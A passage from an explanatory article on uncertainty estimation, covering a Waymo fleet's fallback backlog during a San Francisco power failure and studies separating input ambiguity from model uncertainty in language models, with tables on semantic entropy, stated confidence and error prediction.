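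The evidence can become outdated once the system is in use. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) therefore proposes adjusting the confidence in individual claims as monitoring data arrive. For an uncertainty wrapper, the most useful data would be newly labelled cases from each region.

### When too many cases need the fallback

A cautious rule that works well for one car can cause problems when a whole fleet follows it. In December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed,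 and the delays added to the congestion.

Requests for help can be correlated, just as errors on ten pictures of one dirty sign are. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs help 1% of the time. If the requests are independent, about ten cars need help at any moment, and more than 20 do less than 1% of the time, so a team of 20 seems large enough. But if a power failure raises the rate to 20% for every car, about 200 need help at once.

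The fallback then causes more delay just when more cars use it, because each car waits longer for an answer and blocks others while it is stopped. This raises F in the formula for the limit, so the cars should accept a somewhat higher risk before asking for help. Waymo's remedy fits this reasoning. It said it was giving its cars information about power failures so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

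Stopping is not always a safe fallback either. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, has long argued for a minimum standard for what counts as a safe state, because a car that pauses in a moving lane may create a new danger. He also suspects that poor handling of the queue can delay cars even longer than a shortage of staff, for example if one stranded taxi blocks another that has already received its answer. Leong (2026), in *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*, reports that US regulators have since pressed developers about driverless cars that obstruct emergency services.

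The cars should not be made less cautious everywhere. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that in November 2026 Waymo recalled its taxis over how they handled closed freeway lanes and junctions where people were directing traffic. One had tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. A dark traffic light and a police officer's signal both depart from the normal rules of the road, but a car that proceeds carefully is usually right at the dark light and may be badly wrong when an officer is signaling. A limit that depends on the situation has to distinguish between the two.

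## Does the separation work for language models?

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is also a data-driven component, and its errors can come from a poor input or from the model itself. The main deficits of a photograph, such as blur and darkness, are physical, so a car can often measure them. Deficits in a text are harder to measure because they are mostly in its meaning.

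### What counts as a poor text input?

| Input | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?", when there are several films | Ask which film |
| Missing context | "Who is the president of this country?" | Supply the country and the date |
| Bad scan or transcript | An invoice on which a 3 could be an 8 | Scan it again |
| Irrelevant retrieved documents | One relevant contract among hundreds of others | Search better |
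| Clear question, answer unknown to the model | A precise question about an obscure treaty | Use a better model or a reference work |

Only the last row describes a deficit of the model. Irrelevant documents are the easiest of the other deficits to study, because researchers can ask the same question with and without them. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked the flagship models of six companies 41 questions, three times each, about an invented collection of financial documents. In one condition, a model could search only the documents that contained the answer. In the other, it had to search the whole collection.

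The error rate rose for all six models. The increase ranged from 4.1 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol (from 17.1% to 21.1%) to 17.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro (from 14.8% to 32.5%). By the subtraction used earlier for rain, these increases are the input-quality uncertainty, but they don't show what went wrong. Sánchez points out that a model may have failed to find the right passage or misread it, and that the automatic grader may have rejected a valid answer. Several of the study's conclusions depended on the grader.

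Sánchez also tested five of the six models on pictures of charts, drawn as screenshots or newspaper scans. That test did not vary the pictures' legibility, so it provides no estimate of how much a bad scan increases the risk.

### Answering several versions of a question

For ambiguous questions, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, proposed a way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty:

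1. A language model writes several clarified versions of the question, such as one for each *Jungle Book* film.
2. The model under test answers each version several times.
3. A language model groups the answers that mean the same thing.
4. The researchers compare the answers between versions and within each version.

If X is the question, C the clarification and Y the answer, then

H(Y | X) = I(Y; C | X) + E[H(Y | X, C)]

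The left side is the entropy of all the answers pooled. The first term on the right is the disagreement between answers to different versions of the input, which Hou and colleagues attribute to the input. The second is the average entropy of the answers to a single version, which they attribute to the model. This is the formula for ensembles with the roles of the input and the model reversed, because here the input varies and the model stays the same.

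Suppose three models answer two versions of the *Jungle Book* question. The right answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film.

| Model | Answers for 1967 | Answers for 2016 | Between versions | Within a version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows both films | Holloway 100% | Johansson 80%, another name 20% | 1.00 bit | 0.36 bits |
| Knows neither | Four names, 25% each | The same four names, 25% each | 0 bits | 2 bits |
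| Knows only the 2016 film | Johansson 100% | Johansson 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits |

For the first model, the pooled answers are 50% Holloway, 40% Johansson and 10% another name, with an entropy of 1.36 bits. The entropy within a version is 0 for 1967 and 0.72 bits for 2016, or 0.36 on average, which leaves 1.00 bit of disagreement between the versions. The third model has no measured uncertainty of either kind, although the question is ambiguous and the model is wrong about the 1967 film.

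Hou and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5, a model that is now very old, with ten answers per question. They first used the total entropy to predict which answers were wrong. On 200 factual questions, this gave an AUROC of 0.72, against 0.70 for asking the model how confident it was. On school mathematics problems, the AUROC was 0.90 for total entropy and 0.58 for asking the model.

They then used the disagreement between versions to detect ambiguous questions. On 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset with ambiguous questions marked by people, this method had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with about 0.55 for the other methods. Its AUROC rose to 0.90 when the clarifications were written by people instead of a model. Writing good clarifications was therefore the main difficulty, at least with the models of the time.

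The method depends on the model's answers being well calibrated, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the second term differs from the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty. It is also slow, because five versions with ten answers each would take 50 answers to one question. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) argues that medical question answering needs something faster.

### Ambiguous for whom?

A more basic problem is that the uncertainty attributed to the input depends on the model, as it did when developers retrained the sign classifier on more data from rainy conditions. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026), the source of the *Jungle Book* question, distinguishes the ambiguity of a question from its ambiguity for a particular model. The first depends on how many right answers exist, and the second on how many of those the model can give. The model that knows only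 one film can give only one answer, so the question is not ambiguous for that model.

Tang and colleagues also define what makes a clarification valid, which earlier work often left vague. A valid clarification must have exactly one right answer, and that answer must also be a right answer to the original question. Clarifications that lead to the same answer count as one.

The CircleClar method uses this definition as a test. The model lists all the answers it considers plausible and writes a clarified question for each. It then answers each clarified question several times, and the method keeps an answer only if the model reliably repeats it. If no answer remains, the system should decline to answer. If one remains, it should give that answer, and if several remain, it should ask the user what they meant.

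The evaluation covered four models, two sets of ambiguous factual questions and one set of ambiguous database requests. CircleClar found the set of available answers most accurately in seven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. It was also the best method overall at detecting whether a question was ambiguous for the model, a task on which most older methods were close to chance. Its advantage shrank with stronger models, and on the database requests, asking GPT-5.5 once for all plausible answers worked slightly better. CircleClar cannot detect a factual mistake that the model repeats every time.

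### Do uncertainty measures still work on ambiguous questions?

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) provides the most controlled comparison. It applies 16 uncertainty measures to five models, using 539 sets of three related questions written for the study. In each set, one question has a single right answer, one has several acceptable answers, and one lacks a detail needed to answer it. People checked every question.

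They scored each measure by how much the remaining answers improve when the most uncertain ones are discarded. A score of 0 means no better than discarding at random, and 1 is perfect. For the ambiguous questions, only asking for clarification or declining to answer counted as right. The averages for four of the measures were:

| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous |
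|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the generated text | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Semantic entropy (spread of meanings among sampled answers) | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Semantic density (closeness of sampled answers to the main one) | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 measures got worse on average in both harder conditions, but for opposite reasons. When a question has several right answers, a model that has learned them spreads its probability over them, so good answers look uncertain. The models tend to answer ambiguous questions consistently according to one meaning, which makes the answers look more certain than they should.

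The models asked for clarification at most 3.5% of the time, and GPT-4.1 never did. The instructions to reply in one sentence with only the answer probably contributed to this. A smaller test on the newer GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 showed the same decline in the uncertainty measures, although adding ambiguous questions reduced the score for stated confidence by less than 0.1 for both models.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain mathematically why the separation is difficult when a question has several right answers. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often. It may have learned the truth perfectly, if both answers are right and equally common, or it may have a serious gap in its knowledge, if only one is right. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so no calculation based on them alone can tell the cases apart.

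To test this, the researchers estimated how common each right answer is by counting mentions in Wikipedia. For a question asking for a princess in the film *Frozen*, this gave 67% Elsa and 33% Anna. They then measured how often semantic entropy correctly ranked two questions by the model's true lack of knowledge. Guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.91 on questions with one right answer, but only 0.52 to 0.67 on questions that could have several.

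These low scores do not directly measure how well semantic entropy predicts errors. A model that nearly always answers "Elsa" has a large gap in its knowledge by Tomov and colleagues' definition, because it rarely answers "Anna". A user who wanted the name of one princess would still get a right answer every time. *Why Don't You Know?* counted any valid answer as right, so its smaller decline is more relevant to the risk of error.

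### Asking the model how sure it is

Asking a language model for its confidence takes the least effort of any method, but the results vary widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked models how confident they were in their answers to multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Always stating 50% would score 0.25. Two models did better than the human tester. Newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

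Models' estimates are worse on harder tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average stated chance was 61.7%, but it settled only 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.092 it would have scored by always stating 10.3%. Part of the gap may come from selection, since choosing problems with high estimates favours overestimates. The model tended to give higher chances to the problems it settled, so its estimates could still be useful after recalibration.

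Recalibration cannot help if a model's stated confidence is unrelated to whether its answer is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) is a case study in which six models judged the age of an author. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. Average confidence differed greatly between models, so a stated confidence mostly indicated which model had answered. In the chart test by Sánchez, Gemini 3.1 Pro stated an average confidence of 98% and was right 84% of the time, while Fable 5 stated 89% and was right 97% of the time.

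### Predicting errors from the question

Some researchers train a second model to predict which answers will be right, much as Risk Advisor does for classifiers. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) includes a predictor that is given only the question and the name of the model that will answer it. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues instead use the model's internal state after it has processed the question but before it starts to answer. A simple predictor they trained on trivia questions also worked on other kinds of factual question and beat the model's stated confidence, but it did poorly on mathematical reasoning.

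Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, trained one error predictor for ambiguous questions and one for clear questions, and weighted the two by the estimated probability that a question was ambiguous. For Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA, this raised the score of semantic entropy from 0.421 to 0.513, on the same scale as in the table above. When the predictor used all six of their uncertainty measures, the score rose only from 0.555 to 0.571.

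Ambiguity itself may not explain the larger gain. On a set of trivia questions, the estimated ambiguity raised one weak measure's score from 0.204 to 0.568, but the dataset's ambiguity labels left it almost unchanged, at 0.196. The researchers suggest that a graded estimate is more useful than a yes-or-no label. A simpler explanation is that they calculated the ambiguity estimate from the model's own answers, so it also contained information about errors. They also tuned the predictors on the same questions they used for most of the reported scores, so the gains may be somewhat too high.

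### What carries over from the wrapper

None of these studies put an uncertainty wrapper around a language model, but the wrapper's measured factors, separate calibration data and upper bounds would work unchanged. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how people express confidence, not how often its own answers are right, but accepts that held-out data or conformal prediction can provide the missing calibration.

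The results Sánchez reports for GPT-5.6 Sol on the full document collection show how a factor could work. In 25 of the 123 runs, the model used up its search budget and had to answer with what it had found. It was wrong in 14 of those runs and in 12 of the other 98. At 99% confidence, the upper bounds on the error rate are 78% and 22%, compared with 31% for all runs. The true bounds would be higher because the runs repeat the same 41 questions. Developers would also have to choose the split using other data. The effect differs between models. Fable 5 was wrong in 28% of the runs in which it used up its budget, half the rate of GPT-5.6 Sol.

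### What is harder

The first difficulty is defining a wrong answer. A traffic sign has one correct label, but an answer in words can be partly right, or true but unsupported by the source documents. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) therefore treats correctness and grounding in the sources as separate things to predict. Even for short factual answers, the measured error rate depends heavily on the grader. In the study by Staliūnaitė and colleagues, one automatic grader accepted 53% of Qwen3-14B's answers on AmbigQA, and a stricter one accepted 33%. The stricter grader rejected "2001", for example, when the reference answer was "2001 fiscal year". An upper bound on the error rate is therefore valid only for the grader used to calculate it.

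People can also ask a general-purpose language model about anything, whereas the developers of a sign classifier can list the signs and weather conditions it will have to handle. Some error predictors work on trivia but fail on mathematics, so an estimate based on one subject may be a poor guide to another. A narrower product, such as a system that answers questions about one company's contracts, would suit a wrapper better because its developers could collect representative questions.

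Errors also accumulate when a task has many steps. In Sánchez's tests, all six models correctly answered every question that required two linked look-ups when they had only the relevant documents. On questions that required five look-ups, they were right 55% to 86% of the time with those documents alone and 38% to 71% of the time with the full collection. The five-look-up figures are rough because they come from only seven questions.

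If every step has an error bound of 1%, the risk that at least one of five steps goes wrong is at most 5%, however the errors depend on one another. For 100 steps, the same calculation gives a useless limit of 100%. Developers can instead mark whole tasks right or wrong, much as Groß and colleagues did with the combined answer for a series of pictures. This also gives credit to a model that corrects its mistakes along the way. To show an error rate below 1% at 99% confidence, developers would need at least 459 independent tasks with no errors. Running that many would cost only a few hundred dollars at the prices Sánchez paid, so most of the expense would probably be in writing the tasks and checking the answers.
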